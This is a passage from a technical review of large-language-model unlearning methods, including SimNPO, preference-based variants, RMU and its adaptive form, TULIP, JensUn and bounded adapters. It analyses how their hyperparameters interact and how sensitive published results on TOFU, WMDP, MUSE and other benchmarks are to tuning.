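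Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias. Their alternative, SimNPO, has no reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length. Let p̄ = p^(1/|y|) be the average probability per token, as a geometric mean. The SimNPO loss is

L_SimNPO(θ) = (2/β) · E_f[log(1 + exp(δ) · p̄^β)]

where δ is a margin. (The paper writes γ for it.) The gradient weight becomes

w = (1/|y|) · 2 exp(δ) p̄^β / (1 + exp(δ) p̄^β)

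Useful values of β are much larger in SimNPO than in NPO, because an average over tokens changes far less than a sum. If δ = 0 and the original model gives the answer a probability close to 1, SimNPO's weight at β equals 1/|y| times NPO's weight at β/|y|. For a 40-token answer, β = 4 in SimNPO therefore switches forgetting off at about the same point as β = 0.1 in NPO. A SimNPO run at β = 0.1 would behave almost like gradient ascent with a length correction.

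The factor 1/|y| also changes the balance between the forget and retain losses. On that 40-token answer, SimNPO's forget gradient starts out 40 times smaller than NPO's, so the same α gives the retain loss 40 times as much relative weight. For both reasons, settings tuned for NPO are a poor starting point for SimNPO.

A positive margin delays the switch-off. The table gives the average token probability at which the weight falls to 0.5/|y|, calculated from the formula.

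| β | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The margin lowers this probability by a factor of exp(δ/β), so the same δ has a stronger effect when β is small. It also raises the initial weight by up to 46% for δ = 1. Raising δ and lowering β both prolong forgetting, so a sweep of one is hard to interpret without the other. Fan and colleagues set δ to 0 by default and warn that a larger margin can make utility drop faster, which fits the formula.

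The evidence that SimNPO improves on NPO varies in strength. On forget05 with Llama-2-7B, averaged over five runs, forget quality was 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO, and utility was 0.58 and 0.57. These forget quality scores are p-values and correspond to distances from the retain-only model of about 0.045 and 0.065, so the two methods differ little on this measure. The difference is also small in a test of whether NPO neglects short answers. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer half. With 100 questions in each half, the distances would be 0.11 and 0.09, a difference of two questions in a hundred.

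Results on real text are more convincing. A model scored 67.0 on questions about retained material before unlearning the Harry Potter books, 48.3 after unlearning them with SimNPO, and 23.7 with NPO. A controlled experiment by Fan and colleagues also supports the argument about length. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on artificial sequences and had it forget a mixture of long and short ones. NPO had to damage retained data more than SimNPO did to forget the short sequences as thoroughly as a retrained model.

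Much of the benefit on TOFU probably comes from the length correction. The original model already gives forget answers an average token probability of 0.99, so NPO's reference term is nearly the same for all of them. In the paper, a version with β = 0, which is gradient difference with each answer's loss divided by its length, also did better than ordinary gradient difference.

### Adding a preferred answer: IdkDPO and AltPO

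NPO drops the preferred answer from DPO, so it trains the model to avoid an answer without offering a replacement. Two related methods restore the preferred answer. IdkDPO uses a refusal such as "I don't know". AltPO, introduced in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna et al., 2024), uses a plausible wrong answer to the same question, which the original model generates when instructed to change the facts.

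If r_a is the preferred answer's current probability divided by its original one, both methods minimise

(2/β) · E_f[log(1 + (r/r_a)^β)]

plus a weighted retain loss. The gradient lowers the forget answer and raises the preferred one with the same weight, which is NPO's w with r replaced by r/r_a. Progress on either answer therefore reduces the push on both. If log r = −20 and log r_a = +20, the weight at β = 0.1 is 0.04, compared with 0.24 in NPO.

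The alternative answer affects the choice of β. A model that has memorised TOFU is very unlikely to reply "I don't know", so the probability of that reply can rise enormously, and IdkDPO's gradient may approach zero early. The probability of an alternative answer that keeps most of the original wording has less room to rise. The same β therefore probably has a stronger effect in IdkDPO than in AltPO. The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the forget answer's probability falls faster.

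Mekala and colleagues ran a grid search for each method on Llama-2-7B and averaged the results over three seeds. They also asked GPT-4o mini whether each reply to a forget question was sensible and consistent with the question. Each cell lists forget quality, model utility and the share of replies that passed this check.

| Method | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.46 / 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.24 / 0.63 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.64 / 0.20 |
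| IdkDPO | 0.60 / 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.37 / 0.59 / 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.94 / 0.62 / 0.83 | 0.26 / 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.62 / 0.86 |

After tuning, all three methods pass the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on every split, and most keep nearly all of the original utility of 0.62. They differ much more in the quality of their replies. On forget10, only 20% of NPO's replies were acceptable, though another table in the same paper gives 52%, so the exact figure is uncertain. The search selected configurations by forget quality and utility, neither of which measures the quality of the text generated in reply to forget questions. Another NPO setting might have produced better text with slightly lower scores on those two metrics.

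AltPO adds one more setting, the number of alternative answers per question. With 1, 2, 5 and 10 alternatives on forget10, forget quality was 0.06, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.25, while utility stayed at 0.62 or 0.63. These p-values correspond to distances of roughly 0.09, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.07. All four pass the usual threshold, though one and two alternatives only just do, so the working range covers at least a factor of ten. The researchers kept the total amount of training constant, so runs with more alternatives made fewer passes over each one.

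Their ablations give the best support for the preference form of the loss. When they replaced it with plain gradient ascent on the forget answer and ordinary training on the alternatives, forget quality on forget10 fell from 0.74 to 0.14, and acceptable replies fell from 88% to 49%. Training on the alternatives without pushing down the original answer failed completely, with a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵.

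### Claims of stability

The original papers describe these methods as stable, and there is good evidence that they are stable over the course of training. In the TOFU runs by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality on forget01 at the sixth update and then collapsed, while NPO rose to a plateau. The plateau is partly due to the learning rate, which decayed linearly towards zero, but gradient ascent collapsed under the same schedule. Mekala and colleagues similarly found that AltPO's scores changed more steadily during training than those of the other methods.

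These curves show stability during a run at chosen settings, but not that a method would still work with a different learning rate, β or α. A run can also plateau at the wrong level.

In Fan and colleagues' comparison on the MUSE news articles, NPO removed too little of the factual knowledge and too much of the wording. The model's score on questions about the forgotten articles fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, whereas the retrained model scored 33.3. The unlearned model's word-for-word recall score was 2.5, far below the retrained model's 20.8. It also lost almost a third of its utility, with its score on retained material falling from 54.3 to 37.6. SimNPO did somewhat better on the facts, at 44.8, but its score on retained material was only 39.7.

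Wang and colleagues observed both problems on TOFU. Without calibration, NPO on forget05 lowered Llama-2-7B's extraction strength on retained data from 0.828 to 0.499, while extraction strength on the forget set was still 0.089. The average gradient weight dropped to nearly zero soon after the first epoch, and the scores hardly changed after that. They call this incomplete unlearning, which may be too harsh a judgment of the forget-set score, because even a model trained only on the retained data can sometimes guess the last words of an answer and would not score exactly zero.

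The gradient weight w explains how the two failures can occur together. The early updates are almost as strong as those of gradient ascent and do most of the damage to retained data. Then w falls, and the model keeps whatever it has not yet forgotten from the forget set. A lower learning rate or a larger α addresses the early damage, and a smaller β or a longer run addresses the remaining knowledge. Changing only β reduces one problem but worsens the other.

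With other settings, NPO can also over-unlearn the forget set, as it did with Adam in Lang and colleagues' optimiser experiments.

Whether IdkDPO passes the forget quality threshold can depend on tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested it with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and it failed on both forget05 and forget10. Mekala and colleagues tuned it with a grid search, using the same model and also training for ten epochs, and it passed on both, with scores of 0.18 and 0.37.

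## Representation methods: steering strength and choice of layer

Representation methods act on a model's internal activations, so their main settings are the choice of layer and the steering strength. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, is the standard example.

### How RMU works

Inside a language model, each token has an activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer adds something to this vector and passes the sum on. An RMU run works as follows:

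1. Choose a layer ℓ.
2. Draw a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and keep it for the whole run.
3. On forget text, train the model to move each token's activation at layer ℓ towards c·u.
4. On retain text, train the model to keep its activations at layer ℓ where they were originally.
5. Update only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, and within them only the feed-forward blocks.

The loss is

L_RMU(θ) = E_f[‖h(θ) − c·u‖²] + α · E_r[‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²]

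where h is the activation at layer ℓ, θ₀ is the original model's weights, and the averages run over tokens.

The layers above ℓ stay as they were, but on forget text they now receive an input they can't use. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about 30 layers. After RMU, even the top-scoring tokens in its answers to WMDP questions tended to have lower scores than before. The model had become less confident in every continuation, which would explain why it produces wrong or meaningless answers.

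The choice of direction seems to matter little. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, but Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations longer, and that random directions worked just as well. These random directions are also fairly similar to each other, with a cosine of about 0.75 between any two, because each entry of u starts as a random number between 0 and 1. This leaves c, ℓ and α as the settings most in need of tuning.

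### Why c and the layer depend on each other

Activations usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to the running sum, and their typical length also varies between models. The same value of c can therefore be large relative to the activations in one layer and tiny in another.

Suppose c = 6.5, and forget activations have length 2 at one layer and 60 at another. Assume that the activations start at right angles to u and that training only adds c·u to them.

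| | Length 2 | Length 60 |
|---|---|---|
| c divided by activation length | 3.25 | 0.11 |
| Change in direction after adding c·u | 73° | 6° |
| Fall in the forget loss | 91% | 1% |
| c needed for a 73° change | 6.5 | 195 |

In the first layer, the original activation is only a small part of the result. In the second, it barely changes, so the next layer receives almost the same input as before. Using c = 195 in every layer would not solve this, because it would make the first layer's activations almost 100 times longer.

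In principle, the forget loss in the second layer could still fall to nearly zero if the activation shrank from 60 to 6.5 and turned towards u. Nearly all of the initial gradient points towards shrinking the activation. But this is probably hard for RMU. The three trained layers can fairly easily add the same vector to every forget token, whereas to shrink the activation they would have to cancel what all the earlier layers contributed, which takes a different correction for each token.

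The effect of c also depends on the retain weight α. The gradient of a squared distance with respect to the activations is proportional to the distance, so when c is well above the activation length, the forget loss starts with a gradient roughly proportional to c. The weighted retain loss has an equally large gradient once retain activations have moved by about c/α. Raising c at a fixed α therefore pushes the forget activations further and also lets the retain activations drift further. This is only a rough guide, because a change in the weights rarely moves both kinds of activation by the same amount.

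A search that tunes these settings one at a time could easily miss good combinations. *OpenUnlearning*'s grid tests each value of c with each layer, but the values of c are a factor of ten apart, so a narrow working range could fall between them. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes the target layer, the updated layers, the subset of parameters and c as "tuned independently". If this means one at a time, that search would have the same weakness.

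### Published settings for WMDP

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and two larger open models, removing biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge in the same run. The last three columns show percentage accuracy before and after unlearning. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | ℓ | c | α | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
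| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

All three models unlearn most of the hazardous knowledge and lose at most two points on MMLU, although their settings are very different. Zephyr and Mixtral use the same layer, but their values of c differ by a factor of 46. The ratio c/α is about 0.005 for Zephyr, 0.19 for Mixtral and 0.86 for Yi, so c is not proportional to α across the three configurations. The relative depth of the chosen layer is more consistent, at roughly a quarter of the way up each network.

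Li and colleagues found these settings by searching every layer from the third to the last and trying 150, 300 and 500 updates. They also tuned α, but they give no search range for it or for c. The values of c seem to come partly from the earlier version of the method, since they gave the random vectors the same length as its steering vectors.

The number of updates can matter as much as the steering coefficient c. On Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text stayed near their original length for about 200 updates and then grew rapidly. Stopping at 150 updates would have made c = 300 look too weak.

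Overall MMLU accuracy is also insensitive to losses in single subjects. On Zephyr, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 25.9 on virology, which is chance level, and from 65 to 45 on computer security. These are only two of the test's 57 subjects, so the overall score barely moved. A working range based on overall MMLU would therefore be wider than one that also required the model to stay accurate on virology. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which does little to protect subjects close to the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues had also collected texts on general biology and computing for this purpose, but found that RMU worked better without them, because training on related material partly restored the hazardous knowledge.

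### Sweeps of c and the layer

Dang and colleagues varied c on the same benchmark. As c rose, WMDP accuracy fell faster and further, and the forget activations aligned more closely with u, until most had a cosine similarity near 1. But large values also significantly reduced MMLU accuracy. Their standard setup uses α = 1,200. If they kept that value throughout the sweep, each increase in c also weakened the protection of retained data, and raising α with c might have prevented some of the drop in MMLU accuracy.

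They then fixed c at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr at every layer from 3 to 31. It worked only at layers 3 to 10, less than a third of the network.

The paper attributes this to the length of the activations. In the early layers, forget activations started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training, and the forget loss converged. From the middle layers on, they were already longer than 6.5 and stayed the same length, so the loss never converged. This matches the column for length 60 in the example above.

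Dang and colleagues added a fixed amount of noise to activations at different depths in three models and measured the relative change in a later layer's output. The change was smaller at greater depths. Late layers may therefore need a larger c both because their activations have larger norms and because the layers above them are less sensitive to changes.

Repeating the layer sweep with several fixed values of c would test the length explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, a larger c should improve results at the late layers and worsen them at the early ones.

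In one variant of RMU, from *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the target is the original activation plus a random vector of length c. The loss can then reach zero without the activation having to shrink. But c must still suit the layer, because adding a vector of length 6.5 to an activation of length 60 would turn it by only 6°.

### Settings for memorised text

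On TOFU, where the model has memorised specific answers, Wang, Han and colleagues chose layer 9 with c = 4 for Phi-1.5 and layer 21 with c = 2 for Llama-2-7B. The scores below are extraction strength on the forget set after calibration.

| Model | | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | before unlearning | 0.597 | 0.562 | 0.530 |
| Phi-1.5 | RMU | 0.468 | 0.425 | 0.521 |
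| Llama-2-7B | before unlearning | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 |

Even with tuned settings, RMU left more than half of the original extraction strength in all six cases, and on forget10 it removed almost none of it. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty removed more in every case.

These results may understate RMU's performance, because the formula that Wang, Han and colleagues give has no retain weight. If their runs followed it, the retain weight α was effectively 1, compared with 350 to 1,600 in the WMDP experiments. A weight that low would have let unlearning damage the model badly, and calibration would then have undone much of the forgetting.

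Judging by the results on Zephyr, layer 21 with c = 2 also looks like it should fail. A difference in how the papers define u may explain this. Li and colleagues scale u to length 1, while Wang, Han and colleagues describe it only as a vector with entries between 0 and 1. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, such a vector has a length of about 37, so c = 2 would mean a target of length 74. Reusing a value of c therefore requires knowing which definition of u it was used with.

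In *REVS* (2024), the researchers adapted RMU to remove single sensitive tokens from two models, Llama-3-8B and the older GPT-J-6B. They used layer 7 throughout and searched over the learning rate, the number of epochs, α and c. The chosen settings were:

| Model | Data to remove | c | α | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | social security numbers | 1 | 1 | 6.8·10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-3-8B | email addresses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.8·10⁻⁴ |
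| GPT-J-6B | social security numbers | 1,000 | 100 | 5.2·10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-J-6B | email addresses | 0.161 | 329 | 7.7·10⁻⁴ |

The chosen c differed between the two datasets by a factor of 1,000 for Llama and about 6,000 for GPT-J, even though the layer was the same within each model. Activation length is unlikely to vary nearly that much between two kinds of short text, so it can't explain the difference. On Llama, c/α was 1 for both datasets, so the two configurations may be more alike than they look, but the GPT-J settings don't follow this pattern. With c = 0.161, the target is so close to zero that the method mostly pushes the activations toward zero.

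A list of the best configurations doesn't show how much worse the others were. The best c may really vary this much, or many values may work about equally well, in which case which one scores best is largely luck. Either way, these settings are of little use as defaults for a new dataset.

### Setting c from the activation length

Dang and colleagues' solution, Adaptive RMU, makes the target a multiple of each forget example's original activation length:

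target = ρ · ‖h(θ₀)‖ · u

(They write β for ρ.) In the earlier example, ρ = 3.25 gives a target of length 6.5 in the first layer and 195 in the second, so the activations turn by 73° in both.

This also makes it easier to reuse the same α across layers. The two losses now balance when retain activations have moved by about ρ/α of the forget activations' length, or about 0.4% for ρ = 5 and α = 1,200. In ordinary RMU, that percentage shrinks as activations get longer.

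Adaptive RMU still has a setting to tune, ρ. Dang and colleagues tried values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5. They acknowledge that the method leaves the problem partly unsolved, but argue that it greatly reduces the search, because RMU requires searching over both c and the layer, whereas Adaptive RMU requires searching only over ρ once the layer is fixed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since RMU also requires searching only over c once the layer is fixed. Adaptive RMU reduces tuning only if one value of ρ suits many layers.

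The results partly support that. At layer 7 of Zephyr, the two versions scored as follows:

| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU, c = 6.5 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU, ρ = 5 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Adaptive RMU caused more forgetting than RMU but also more loss of general ability. RMU might do the same with a slightly larger c. The two methods' biosecurity scores differ by only about twice as much as the scores of this RMU run and Li and colleagues' run, which used the same layer, c and α and scored 31.2.

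The improvement at layers 11 to 31 is more important. Adaptive RMU's average accuracy there was 15.6% lower than RMU's on the biosecurity questions and 9.6% lower on cybersecurity, which is good evidence that a fixed c was a large part of the problem. However, if RMU removed almost nothing at these layers, Adaptive RMU still averaged roughly 48% to 54% on biosecurity, depending on whether the 15.6% is in percentage points or relative to RMU's score. It reached 23.7% at layer 7. Scaling the target therefore makes the later layers somewhat usable, but the choice of layer still matters.

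*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, also adopts the scaled target and describes the scaling as making the process more stable.

### Choosing the layer automatically

LUNAR, another representation method, moves activations on the forget set towards those that normally lead to a refusal. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that LUNAR picks the layer that best elicits refusals and uses it for the entire forget set. This replaces a search over layers with a fixed criterion, but one layer still has to suit every example.

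Kim and colleagues compared a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on all of TOFU with the retain-only model for forget05. On forget questions, the retain-only model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, mostly ones that require no knowledge of the fictitious author. It predicted every token correctly when they replaced a single activation vector, at a suitable layer, with the matching vector from the fully trained model. The transplanted vector must therefore already contain the answer, which the upper layers can read out even though the retain-only model has never seen the facts.

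The layer at which this began to work, and kept working at all later layers, varied widely from token to token. Kim and colleagues call it the formation–readout boundary. Finding it this way takes a retain-only model, so their method, TULIP, uses a shortcut called the logit lens. It applies the model's final output step to the activation at each layer and reads off the most likely token. The estimated boundary is the earliest layer from which the correct token stays in first place up to the top. TULIP then trains the model to make the activation at that layer perpendicular to the output vector of the correct token:

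L_TULIP(θ) = γ · E_f[cos²(h, w)] + E_r[average over all layers of ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²]

Here w is the output vector, and h in the first term is the normalised activation at the estimated boundary.

In one sweep, Kim and colleagues used this loss but applied it at the same layer for every example. Utility was stable across most layers, while forget quality peaked near the second-to-last layer and stayed below TULIP's. The RMU sweep found nearly the opposite, with only early layers working. Late layers therefore probably failed in RMU because it fixes c and trains only three layers, not because they are unsuitable in general. In a second sweep, Kim and colleagues moved each example's layer a fixed distance above or below its estimated boundary, and forget quality was highest with no shift. Both of their sweeps used a single seed.

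With the layers that TULIP had selected, RMU's forget quality on forget05 rose from 0.088 to 0.394, and its utility barely changed, from 0.942 to 0.937. The implied distance from the retain-only model fell from 0.125 to 0.09, a difference of seven questions out of 200. For NPO, the distance fell by only two questions, but utility rose from 0.859 to 0.945. Each result comes from a single run, so the gain in NPO's utility is more convincing than either gain in forget quality.

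The next table gives forget quality on forget05 and then forget10, averaged over three runs.

| Model | RMU | LUNAR | TULIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 / 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.16 | 0.89 / 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.51 |

At the 0.05 threshold, TULIP passes in all six cases, LUNAR in five and RMU in four. An automatic criterion doesn't guarantee stable results. LUNAR uses one, but its score of 0.54 on the largest model has a standard deviation of 0.41, and it failed on the same split with the smallest model.

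TULIP's advantage is less clear on WMDP. On Zephyr, Kim and colleagues report a biosecurity accuracy of 37.0% and an MMLU accuracy of 52.8% for TULIP, compared with 45.2% and 51.2% for RMU. But Li and colleagues' RMU run on the same model reached 31.2% and 57.1%, better than TULIP on both, even though it also removed cybersecurity knowledge. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap between the two RMU results, but the newer one probably understates what a well-tuned RMU can do.

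TULIP has no c and chooses its layer automatically, but the right value of its forget weight γ (λ in the paper) still depends on the scale of the activations. The forget loss is a squared cosine, which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the length of the activations, while the retain loss is a squared distance, which grows with that length. By the same reasoning as for RMU, a model with activations ten times longer would need a γ about 100 times larger to allow the same relative change in retained activations.

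## Methods built to need less tuning

TULIP automates one setting, while other methods aim to work over a wide range of settings. Some give the forget loss an end point, so training for too long does little further damage. Others adjust the balance between forgetting and retention during training, so they don't need a fixed α. Most of the evidence below comes from the teams that proposed the methods.

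### Replacement answers

IdkNLL, the replacement-target method in the OpenUnlearning grid, trains the model to refuse forget questions. If q is the probability of the next refusal token, the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − q, which shrinks to zero as the model learns to refuse. An IdkNLL run can therefore converge, unlike a gradient ascent run. Once the model refuses reliably, most of the remaining gradient comes from the retain loss, so further training can repair some of the earlier damage.

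UNDIAL uses a milder target. It takes the original model's logits on a forget answer, lowers the correct token's logit by a fixed amount κ, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from an edited version of its own predictions. If the original probability of the correct token was p, the target is

p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(κ))

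For p = 0.99, this gives 0.83 at κ = 3, 0.40 at κ = 5 and 0.0045 at κ = 10. A run can settle at any of these values, but at κ = 3 the model would still usually give the correct token. Changing the learning rate or training for longer would not fix that, because κ determines where the run ends.

A reachable target also doesn't prevent damage to the model during training. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested this on its own dataset, Less Prominent Facts (LPF), which has 100 forget questions and 500 retain questions about historical events such as the Cod Wars. The paper counts a fact as remembered if the model correctly answers any of 15 paraphrases of the question, with or without other questions and answers before it in the prompt. By this test, Llama-3.2-3B remembers 76% of the forget facts before unlearning.

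One of their baselines, KL-Div, uses essentially the same forget loss as IdkNLL, with "No idea" as the refusal, and a KL penalty as the retain loss. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, unlearning left 66% of the forget facts intact. At 3·10⁻⁶ it left 1%, but accuracy on retain questions fell from 48% to 22%. A good rate may lie in between, but the working range can't span more than a factor of three.

Refusal training can also look stable because it has so little effect. On RWKU, Singh and colleagues tested a version without a retain loss, called rejection tuning, on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. It left both general ability and the target knowledge almost unchanged. Strict accuracy on the target knowledge fell only from 91.0% to 89.1% on fill-in-the-blank probes and from 78.6% to 74.8% on questions. They used the benchmark's learning rate of 5·10⁻⁷ for this method without tuning it, so a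 higher rate might have removed more.

### JensUn

Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, also trains towards "No idea", but measures the distance to the target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

The full loss is

L_JensUn(θ) = γ · E_f[JSD(model, refusal)] + α · E_r[JSD(model, original model)]

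Each JSD term lies between 0 and log 2 per token, so both losses are bounded. The gradient also behaves differently at the start. The table shows its total size over all the logits, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Probability of the refusal token | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

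Both gradients vanish as the refusal becomes certain, but only the Jensen–Shannon gradient is also small when the refusal is very unlikely. Singh and colleagues argue that this protects the model, because the retain gradient is zero in the original model and so cannot counteract a large forget gradient there.

This explanation is incomplete, because their runs used AdamW, whose first update is about the same size with either divergence. The advantage more likely comes a few steps later. At q = 0.001, the Jensen–Shannon forget gradient is about 290 times smaller than the KL one, while the retain gradient near the original model is only about four times smaller. Switching from KL to Jensen–Shannon is therefore similar, early in training, to multiplying α by about 70. A KL run with a much higher α at the start might give some of the same benefit, but the paper has no sweep of α for KL-Div.

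There is good evidence that JensUn stabilises as training continues. In one run, the model had lost all the facts it was meant to forget after 100 updates. The retain loss rose for the first 50 updates, then fell and levelled off at around update 175. Singh and colleagues also compared runs of 200 and 400 updates using a win rate, the share of general instructions on which an AI judge prefers the unlearned model's answer to the original's, with ties counted as half. A model as good as the original scores 0.5. Doubling the number of updates raised the win rate from 0.48 to 0.53 for JensUn and from 0.36 to 0.38 for KL-Div, but lowered it from 0.22 to 0.15 for gradient difference. KL-Div also stabilises, but only after most of the damage to the model's general answers has happened.

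The length of the unlearning run still affects relearning. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned JensUn models on the retain set, the model unlearned for 200 updates recovered 23% of the forget facts, and the one unlearned for 400 updates recovered only 3%. Before fine-tuning, the two had scored 0% and 1%, so the forget score couldn't distinguish them.

### What JensUn's sweeps show

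Singh and colleagues write that raising the learning rate or the forget weight lowers forget accuracy but often breaks the model. The experiment they cite varies only the learning rate. These are some of its results on LPF after 60 epochs.

| Method | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | – | 76 | 52.6 | 59.6 | 0.50 |
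| GradDiff | 0.5 | 42 | 60.4 | 59.9 | 0.26 |
| GradDiff | 1 | 0 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.7 | 11 | 24.8 | 57.8 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 1 | 1 | 14.9 | 57.2 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 1 | 35 | 51.1 | 58.6 | 0.39 |
| RMU | 7 | 12 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 0.38 |
| RMU | 10 | 14 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 0.20 |
| SimNPO | 2 | 29 | 70.2 | 58.0 | 0.12 |
| SimNPO | 5 | 8 | 55.4 | 46.4 | 0.01 |
| JensUn | 0.9 | 1 | 44.8 | 59.2 | 0.50 |
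| JensUn | 1 | 0 | 49.2 | 58.6 | 0.48 |

(Retain accuracy can exceed the original because these are paraphrases of questions used in training.)

The claim about the learning rate is well supported for RMU and SimNPO. For gradient difference and NPO, the win rate was already poor at the lowest learning rate tested. Much of this damage doesn't show up in MMLU scores, because MMLU only requires the model to pick one of four options.

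Of the methods tested, only JensUn brings forget accuracy to 5% or less while keeping a win rate of at least 0.45, and it does so at both of its learning rates. This supports the claim that JensUn has a better trade-off, but it provides almost no evidence about sensitivity, because JensUn's two learning rates are only 11% apart, whereas RMU's span a factor of ten.

In a wider test on RWKU, JensUn's strict accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank probes was between 8% and 16% at three learning rates from 6·10⁻⁷ to 2·10⁻⁶. Its general reasoning score stayed between 36.6 and 38.5, compared with 37.6 before unlearning, while gradient difference scored 7.3 and 4.8 at the two rates tested. But JensUn's accuracy on neighbouring facts about related people fell from 59.6% to between 29% and 41%. If the model had to keep 80% of its original accuracy on these facts, none of the three rates would pass.

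The retain weight has a clearer limit. With γ = 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on LPF, the results for JensUn were:

| α | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 49.2 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 49.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 48.8 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 38 | 49.3 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 48 | 50.3 | 0.52 |

By the same thresholds, the working range covers at least a factor of four, from 0.5 to 2, and may extend lower. Between 2 and 3, forgetting fails abruptly. The gradient towards the refusal may explain this. It is tiny when the refusal is very unlikely and grows only as the refusal becomes more likely, which a strong enough retain loss may prevent.

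Retain accuracy and the win rate give no warning of the failure. They hardly change anywhere in the table, and someone who looked only at those two columns would conclude that α doesn't matter. (The win rates come from 100 instructions each, so differences of 0.02 or 0.04 are probably noise.)

This sweep also bears on the claim about the forget weight, because lowering α has nearly the same effect as raising γ. For JensUn, lowering α from 5 to 0.5 completed the forgetting without breaking the model. For gradient difference, the win rate never exceeded 0.31. The claim about the forget weight therefore has less support than the one about the learning rate.

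JensUn's own team ran all of these sweeps, choosing the learning rate first and then varying α. They ran similar searches for several baselines but left NPO out of the α sweep, although Wang and colleagues found that α matters a great deal for it.

### Bounded adapters

Another way to restrain gradient ascent is to limit the change in the weights. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, kept the gradient difference loss but changed the adapters. If W₀ is the frozen weight matrix and A and B are LoRA's two small matrices, the new adapters pass every entry of AB through a bounded function:

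W = W₀ + sin(ω · AB) or W = W₀ + tanh(AB)

No weight can then change by more than 1. The method bounds only the feed-forward layers, where weights and gradients were seen to grow fastest.

The argument for the bound starts from a theorem about gradient ascent in a plain feed-forward network. If the logits grow without limit, either the last layer's weights or its gradients must too. The theorem applies less directly to adapters, because the output layer usually stays frozen and its input is normalised, which limits the logits even without the bound.

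The main results are for Phi-1.5 on TOFU's forget10 split, with adapters of rank 4.

| Method | Forget quality | Implied distance | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff, ordinary LoRA | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| GradDiff, tanh | 0.342 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff, sine with ω = 100 | 0.943 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| maximum entropy, ordinary LoRA | 0.786 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

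Both bounded versions do far better than ordinary gradient difference. So does the method in the last row, which doesn't bound the weights and, like MaxEnt, aims for uniform guesses. It comes within about four questions in 400 of the sine version, so a loss with an end point may be enough on its own.

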